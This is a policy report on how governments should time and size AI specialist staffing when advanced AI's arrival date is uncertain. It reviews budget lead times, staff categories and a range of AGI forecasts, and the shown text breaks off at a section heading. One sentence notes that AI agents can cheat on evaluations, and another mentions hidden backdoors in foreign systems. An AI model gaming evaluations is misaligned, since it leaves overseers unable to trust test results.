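# Public-sector staffing for advanced AI when its arrival date is uncertain

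## What governments have to decide, and when

Public-sector staffing for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding how many AI specialists a government should employ, of what kinds, and from what date. Governments want these specialists to test AI systems, check what companies claim about them, buy systems for public offices, and respond when a system causes harm. The date is the hard part because a government has to commit posts and money well before it knows when it will need the staff. Experts disagree, sometimes by decades, about when much more capable systems will arrive.

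The lead time is the time from deciding to build a team until that team can do its work. It covers funding, hiring, security clearance and learning the job. In the United States, funding alone can take more than a year. Federal agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated by law (Congressional Research Service, *The Executive Budget Process Timeline*). They usually send their requests to the White House budget office in September, 13 months before the fiscal year starts (Congressional Research Service, *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*). The President's request goes to Congress the following February, and the fiscal year begins on 1 October (National Science Foundation, *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*). An agency that asks in September 2027 for a small team to test AI models for dangerous abilities would therefore usually wait until at least October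 2028 for the money.

| Step | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| The agency sends its request to the budget office | September 2027 | 0 |
| The President sends the budget to Congress | February 2028 | 5 |
| The fiscal year begins and the agency can spend | October 2028 | 13 |
| Candidates accept offers | January 2029 | 16 |
| Top Secret clearances come through | July 2029 | 22 |
| The team has learned the work | September 2029 | 24 |

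These dates are illustrative and optimistic. They assume that Congress passes the appropriation on time, that hiring takes three months, and that clearance takes six. The hiring and clearance times are the fast ends of the ranges in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. The two months of learning are a guess. The count also leaves out the work before September. According to the Congressional Research Service, budget preparation starts about 18 months before the fiscal year, and counting from there gives 29 months. An agency that already has vacant posts and money could move faster, and so could one that starts recruits on unclassified work while they wait for clearance.

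Uncertainty about AI adds to the uncertainty that budget officials already face. At any moment an agency is carrying out one year's budget, waiting for Congress to settle the next, and drafting the one after that. The U.S. Department of Education's *Budget Process* says officials draft that last one "with a great deal of uncertainty about economic conditions and congressional actions".

### What an AI timeline dates

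An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People often quote a single year, but a range of probabilities is more useful to a planner because new posts take time to create and fill. Suppose two forecasters both put the middle of their forecast 15 years from now, but one gives a 1 per cent chance of arrival within the next two years and the other gives 15 per cent (both percentages are invented). Quoted as single years, the two forecasts are identical. A government that needs two years to create and fill posts would have to cover those two years with existing staff or with outsiders it can call up at short notice, and the second forecast gives it a much stronger reason to arrange for them. Posts created today would help in the years just after that, and staffing for much later years can be left to a later budget.

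Experts may not be able to agree on even a range of dates for advanced AI. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them, and AI timelines are a fair example. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that officials treat forecasts as defence planners treat scenarios. Defence planners work out what they would do in a particular war without first agreeing on its odds. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, likewise wants public institutions to choose arrangements that would stay usable whether progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. Both works synthesise other people's research, and neither tests its advice on a real agency. The advice seems sound as far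 as it goes, but officials still need odds, because dividing a budget among scenarios means weighing them, even if planners do so without noticing.

A timeline also needs to specify what kind of AI it covers. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields. Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. That is a much more demanding standard, though an older survey defined HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises held in 2024, participants' advice varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they had in mind and the lead time they thought they had.

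The arrival of AGI or HLMI is a poor cue for hiring testers, because a system that falls well short of both could still help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. AI systems are also excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones, so a dangerous ability may appear in a system that nobody would call generally intelligent.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI everywhere except in statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. A federal "Super Intelligence" post may therefore concern ordinary software, although in the industry "superintelligence" usually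 means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Anyone counting federal AI posts has to search for both terms, since some departments use both.

### Which staff for which stage

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a forecast of "arrival" could refer to. The first is demonstration, when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when organisations build the capability into widely used products and workflows. The third is social change, when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast demonstration and economists mostly forecast social change, so a computer scientist can name a much earlier year than an economist and both can be right.

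To respond to a demonstrated AI capability, governments need security specialists and evaluators, who run structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Government testers therefore need access to models before release and enough skill to use it.

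Deployment calls for officials who write the contracts, check that a product does what its vendor promised, and watch how it behaves in use. Sarma and colleagues name no staff for this stage, so this list is an inference from what deployment involves. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that without in-house experts who can assess commercial systems independently, the government will struggle to judge those systems' performance and to keep control of military operations that depend on them.

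To respond to social change, governments need labour and benefits planners, who organise retraining and unemployment insurance. These planners can respond to measured changes in wages and job losses, so they can rely less heavily on forecasts. But Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining places, portable benefits and room in the budget take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass displacement before starting will have nothing ready. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, even retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

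In each case the stage determines when staff must be ready, and governments have to decide to hire them a full lead time earlier. For evaluators, that means hiring before the capability exists, based on a forecast. Buyers might get more warning, but no one knows how much. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. Planners can respond by choosing signposts in advance, which are observable developments that prompt a review of the plan. One candidate is an AI system that completes several weeks' worth of software engineering on its own.

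### Tasks, capacity and people

Talk about staffing gets muddled over the word "capability". AI researchers use it for what a system can do and planners for what an organisation can do, and both senses appear in the study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It helps to keep separate words:

- An *AI capability* is something an AI system can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help.
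- A *response task* is something a government must be able to do to or about an AI system, such as testing a new model for that skill or shutting a model off.
- *State capacity* is what a government has for carrying out its tasks: people, skills, money, legal powers and access.

Staff are only one part of state capacity. An agency could hire ten excellent testers and still fail at the response task because no developer gives them access to unreleased models. Xavier makes the same point about AI readiness in general, calling it a composite that no single law or technology programme provides.

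The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one of three public bodies that come up repeatedly in this field. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI systems for national-security risks. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary announced the change that MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* describes. It has since taken the longer name in the mission statement's title.

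The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in 2023 inside its science and technology department. Its staff test advanced models and study how to make them safer.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The office oversees the EU AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models, so it needs lawyers and investigators as well as testers.

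Governments need staff from quite different professions. Machine-learning researchers and evaluators design the tests and judge whether the results are meaningful, which is hard partly because AI agents can cheat on evaluations, as a post on CAISI's research blog describes. Cyber specialists assess whether a model would help an attacker and look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. Chemical and biological weapons require scientists who know the laboratory work, because a machine-learning researcher cannot tell whether a plausible recipe would work. Intelligence analysts work out what foreign developers have and what they intend to do with it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* treats evaluating foreign AI and coordinating classified threat assessments as work that only the federal government can do, which would mean that some posts could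 not be contracted out entirely.

Procurement officers and lawyers get less attention. Procurement officers need to know what to demand of a vendor and how to check that they got it. Lawyers establish whether the government may inspect a model, restrict it or share its findings, and they resolve conflicts of interest when an expert holds shares in an AI company. Other officials need to understand AI well enough to use it sensibly and to know when to call a specialist. Courses alone may not teach them this. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 2026 House draft of the annual defence bill would require people in critical purchasing roles to demonstrate their proficiency, and bar the defence department from accepting certificates as sufficient proof.

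The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the technical part of this list into eight narrower categories, ranging from safety engineering and model evaluation to hardware and data forensics. It designed them for emergencies, and none covers procurement or benefits planning. A planner who used only these categories would staff the first of RAND's stages well but leave gaps in the other two.

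A government can employ some of these people permanently, as a standing team, and keep others in a reserve of outside experts whom it has vetted and contracted in advance and can call up quickly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy favours a reserve for emergencies, partly because most of the relevant experts work outside government and partly because the people who build the newest systems have the most current knowledge of them. A reserve also takes time to set up, since the government must find, clear and contract its members before an emergency.

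### Three ways to get it wrong

The experts can arrive too late if a dangerous system appears while their posts are still in a budget request or the recruits are waiting for clearance. Extra money at that point would make up very little of the lost time.

Governments can also hire experts too early. They then pay specialists who do not yet have enough to do, the specialists' knowledge goes out of date, and another service goes without the money. Xavier uses the term "evidence dilemma", from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for the choice between acting early, which may lock in weak measures, and waiting for better evidence, which may leave people exposed to harm.

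Governments could also make the mistake of cutting existing staff because they expect AI to replace them. This is easy to do if they confuse what AI has been shown to do with what is already in use. Xavier, drawing on research into digital government, stresses that public bodies benefit from AI only after they change their routines, structures and culture. A model might be able to do a benefits officer's work years before the benefits office is ready to use it. Cutting officers also removes people who can recognize a correct decision, and the office needs such people to check the model's decisions. If the model performs poorly, the office has to hire and train officers again. An overconfident forecast could even lead a government to cut caseworkers too soon while it is still too late in hiring evaluators.

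Regret is a way to compare such errors. It measures how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future would have. If an agency hires early and AI comes late, its regret is the salaries it could have saved, minus the value of the work the team did in the meantime. If it hires late and AI comes early, its regret is the harm that a team in place would have prevented, minus the salaries it saved by waiting. The agency can calculate the salaries from payroll records, but it can only estimate the harm, which may be of a kind that has never happened before.

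## What the evidence says about when advanced AI will arrive

Published forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and many experts think it may not arrive before 2100. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but forecasters also use different methods and predict different milestones. A forecast made in spring 2026 can also be out of date by autumn. Anyone basing a staffing plan on one of these forecasts needs to know how it was made.

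### Surveys of experts

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023 and published it in 2025. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at leading AI venues. The survey team asked for probabilities and dates, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50 per cent for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey a year before. For a milestone they called full automation of labour, it reached 50 per cent in 2116, down from 2164. The answers are now three years old and are useful mainly as history and as an illustration of how much the wording of a question affects forecasts.

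The answers for HLMI and full automation of labour are 69 years apart, although the two milestones sound almost the same. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour means that they could do the same for every occupation. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The survey's wording therefore doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' explanation for the gap, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as the AI capability.

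A more likely explanation is the order of the questions. Before people estimated when full automation would arrive, they had estimated when particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and had thought about which job would go last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured "tasks" in the abstract. Different groups answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. Grace and colleagues did not claim to know the cause. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Planners can conclude that respondents hold these dates loosely.

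The most useful newer survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and compares their forecasts with those of "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked both groups about AGI, which it defined strictly. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

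The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The dates apply only to the 80 per cent of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Adjusting for this gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes one half somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, since the calculation multiplies medians from a group of people.

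The panelists also forecast AGI only indirectly. The institute asked them when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, because no referee could settle whether it does. A panelist who expects the others to be slow to admit it should therefore give a later date than they privately believe. Even specialists can mishandle questions of this type. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had presented one.

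There is already some evidence that the panel's forecasts are too slow. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. A system reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4 per cent a year. It happened within about a year, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Unlikely things do happen, so neither case discredits the panel, but both forecasts erred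 towards slower progress.

### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a forecasting website where volunteers post and revise probabilities, building a public record of their accuracy. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the site's combined forecast in early 2026, from nearly 2,000 contributors, was a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020, the community's median forecast put AGI about 50 years away.

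TechBullion is not a careful source. For example, it gives the 2023 survey's date as 2040, when Grace and colleagues found 2047. Its account is still probably broadly right, since Sarma and colleagues also put the platforms' central estimates in the 2030s and describe a similarly sharp shift to earlier dates.

TechBullion reports that in January 2026 traders on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, put the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 at 40 per cent. This figure isn't directly comparable with Metaculus forecasts, because another company might achieve AGI first.

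For a planner, the main advantage of these platforms is that they react to news much faster than surveys do. The figures above predate the events of autumn 2026, so current forecasts may well give earlier dates. The platforms' weakness is that forecasters get little feedback on a question about 2033 until 2033. Many forecasters also read the same few influential essays, so 2,000 contributors represent far fewer than 2,000 independent opinions.

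### Models based on computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human-level abilities, then use trends in chip prices and spending to project when a company could afford it. They account for better algorithms by using "effective compute", which doubles if a new method gets the same result from half the computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", one of the most influential of these models, based its estimate of the computation needed partly on how much the human brain is thought to perform. Sarma and colleagues say that models of this kind now point to the 2030s.

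Trends in chips and spending are fairly regular, but nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, and the brain may be a poor guide. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to avoid this problem by measuring how useful AI already is and projecting when it will be useful enough. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for it.

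The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets out a simple version. Call U the coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time left is then:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(U needed − 1) ÷ (U today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. U − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. The trouble is that people disagree widely about how much AI helps engineers now:

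| Assumption changed | Resulting date for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | May 2028 |
| U − 1 doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | Spring 2030 |

The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a study by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR thinks its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was 4. A forecast that depends on guessing the current figure is unreliable.

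The full model combines the uplift method with two others, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on the length of coding tasks that AI can finish. In August all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because the same small group chose the inputs for all three. The group's members concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

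### The length of task AI can finish

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely used measure of progress in AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and works out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts.

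| Model | Reported | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (best at the time) | End of 2024 | 41 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Late 2025 | 2 hours 53 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The first two rows come from Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the third from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the last from the Forecasting Research Institute. Officials should always ask about the success rate, as the figures for Opus 4.5 show. A model that can do five-hour tasks half the time, but only half-hour tasks reliably, needs someone to check everything it does. Single measurements are also imprecise. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to too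 little test data.

The extrapolated date depends heavily on judgements about how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must be before AI can replace human programmers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table applies each choice to the May 2026 figure, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and a constant doubling time.

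| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | May 2031 | January 2030 |
| One year of work | August 2030 | June 2029 |

When one forecaster reconsidered two inputs, the forecast moved by about two years. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than these, and the assumption of steady doubling may be wrong. The AI Futures Project reports strong disagreement about whether the doublings will speed up, which can change the forecast enormously. It also doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

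### How Kokotajlo's forecast has moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts get more political attention than anyone else's. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows soon after. Later that year he moved his dates back. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before that point. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. Kokotajlo pointed out that his own dates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

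Since then he and his colleague Eli Lifland have moved earlier at every update:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

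The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. It is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expect this milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

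Others have moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz adds that a plan that works only if the decisive events come in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes they can't come then.

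### The case for early arrival

The argument for early dates depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, projecting past trends forward will give too late a date. Until autumn 2026 outsiders had little direct evidence that this was happening.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the ratio was 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Lifland and colleagues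 get their figure of 1.7 by taking 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and adding it to 1. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They name METR's report as the main reason for their new dates.

This evidence is important but has gaps. METR warned that the index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but the cuts leave governments relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish also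 noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this acceleration. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 154 at the end of 2025, when the index was growing by 15.5 points a year. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the growth at 15 points a year, no faster than before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The index's units are abstract, so nobody can say how many points remain before AGI, but even the public data show no slowdown.

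Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its AI research and development has been automated over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, without allowing for any further speed-up from the automation itself. The data come from Anthropic, which has an interest in its products looking capable.

People who expect human researchers to remain useful often argue that research requires "taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project's August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at making such choices on tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero had not yet published the results, and good taste on checkable tasks is different from knowing which problem deserves a year's work. If the results hold up, they weaken one of the better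 reasons for expecting human researchers to remain the bottleneck.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled a question that had been open since 1859. *AI #196*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a series of such proofs and reports that Claude first produced this one as 17.4 million lines of code that a computer can check. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The proof refutes the claim that AI systems can only recombine what is in their training data. It is weaker evidence about AGI as a whole, because a computer can check a proof line by line but can't check most work that way.

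### The case for late arrival, or for slow effects

Nearly all the results above come from work that is easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a proof or a program because a computer marks each attempt right or wrong, but they have no similarly easy way to mark a diplomatic strategy. If progress on open-ended work stays slower, AGI will arrive later than the benchmarks suggest.

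In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He found that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of the benchmark predict. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If this holds at other companies, it is the best empirical argument for later dates. However, Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found its acceleration, because Anthropic has not released comparable detail.

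Development could also stall. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes. Xavier cites scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that range from a plateau to an acceleration before 2030, and the OECD considered the evidence too thin to rule out any of them. The scenarios predate METR's report, and an early plateau now looks less likely, although METR has little confidence in its finding that nothing major will block progress over the next 12 months.

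Companies or governments might also deliberately slow development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that no such slowdown happens.

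Other evidence for "late" concerns how fast AI spreads once it exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. They mainly argue that its effects will come slowly because people and organisations change slowly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence must follow. A planner could accept all of this and still expect very capable AI in 2028.

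Slow organisations may also slightly affect when advanced AI arrives, because AI companies have bottlenecks too. Staff at Anthropic guessed that AI made them 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence and pointed out that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

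Economic forecasts only help predict how fast AI will spread through the economy. The Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will have raised GDP by just 1.5 per cent by 2035. The OECD, more optimistically, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in highly exposed countries. A government testing team cannot use either figure to predict when a dangerous model will exist, because a model still inside the company that built it barely affects productivity statistics.

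Slow adoption of AI could delay the next AI capability by limiting the money available to develop it. AI companies pay for computing power with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue. If customers take ten years to reorganise around AI, those investors may stop funding the companies before then.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody has yet been able to check a probability forecast for AGI against its arrival, so forecasters have no long record to show whether events they call 50 per cent likely happen about half the time. The dates given in a few predictions have passed, such as Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by 2025. Another date is close. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with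 Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why an outside researcher was sceptical.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. They found that experts contradicted one another, and that expert predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time it was made. Today's forecasts don't show that pattern. Over six years, the median on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to under ten.

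Forecasters also have a short record on smaller questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow, and suggests that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters underestimated progress on a test of hacking skill but overestimated it on a well-known coding test, where they expected 88 per cent and the best model scored 81.

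This evidence does not justify relying on company leaders' forecasts. It covers only eighteen months, the leaders profit from excitement about AI, and a group that always predicts that advanced AI will arrive soon will look accurate whenever progress is fast.

Forecasts of advanced AI can also affect when it arrives. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and some of its authors have since published a plan to delay superintelligence by many years. If governments adopted that plan, the early dates would turn out wrong partly because people had believed them. Forecasts could also speed up AGI's arrival. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called such scenarios practically marketing material for AI companies, which use the promise of AGI to raise money. They spend that money on computing power, which brings AGI closer.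 Marcus also reports that a White House adviser was angry when Kokotajlo postponed his forecast dates in 2025. An agency that had justified its posts with the single year 2027 would have looked wrong then and right a year later, without having learned much about how many people to employ.

Sarma and colleagues suggest giving heavy weight to trends in computing power, because these follow from the economics of hardware, and to capital investment, because investors lose money when they are wrong. They also give weight to the direction in which forecasts have moved, since surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models have all shifted to earlier dates. They trust specific dates least. This seems right, but the methods are less independent than they look, because the people who use them read each other's work. Investors can also make money from AI that falls far short of AGI, so their spending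 is only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Sarma and colleagues say that large language models wrote most of the first draft of their report. The researchers supplied outlines and direction, then reviewed, corrected and revised the text. They say they found invented or wrong citations, outdated facts and overstated claims in the drafts, and checked every reference before publication. The report is a good guide to the debate, but for an exact claim about another study, such as what respondents in 2023 thought "full automation" meant, the study itself is a safer source.

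### A range to plan with

No method is good enough to use alone, but a planner can't safely ignore any of them. One simple way to combine them is to give equal weight to forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The published figures don't cover every date, so several entries in this table are guesses intended to be consistent with those figures.

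| Forecast | AGI by the end of 2028 | AGI by 2033 | After 2065 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 50% | 85% (guess) | 0% (guess) |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | 25% | 50% | 10% (guess) |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 5% (guess) | 10% (guess) | 40% |
| Average | 27% | 48% | 17% |

The 50 per cent is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for 2027 alone, so it is conservative for 2028, but it also assumes no deliberate slowdown. The two older forecasts do not include the autumn's evidence and would probably give earlier dates if they were made today. The three groups also define AGI differently, so the averages are accurate only to about the nearest ten percentage points.

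A planner who disregards the AI Futures Project and averages the other two gets a 15 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. One who gives it half the weight gets about 33 per cent. A defensible forecast is therefore a 15 to 35 per cent chance by the end of 2028, an even chance by about 2034, and at least a one in ten chance that AGI comes after 2065 or never. A planner who prepares only for 2027, or only for 2050, has to explain why most of the evidence is wrong.

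The 2028 figure matters most for an agency that starts today and needs two years to build a team. By that figure, the chance that AGI arrives before the new staff are ready is roughly between one in seven and one in three. A narrower but still dangerous AI capability is more likely to arrive by then, and UK AISI's tests suggest that one already exists in computer security.

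## What a wrong forecast costs

Since 2025 governments have made versions of all three errors, and the best-documented cases come from the United States. These cases are hard to interpret because officials often cut staff for reasons that had little to do with AI, the company at the centre of the main episode was fighting the Pentagon in court, and nobody can know how the spring of 2026 would have gone with a better-staffed government. Any account of the harm therefore relies partly on records and partly on estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

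### Too late: Claude Mythos Preview

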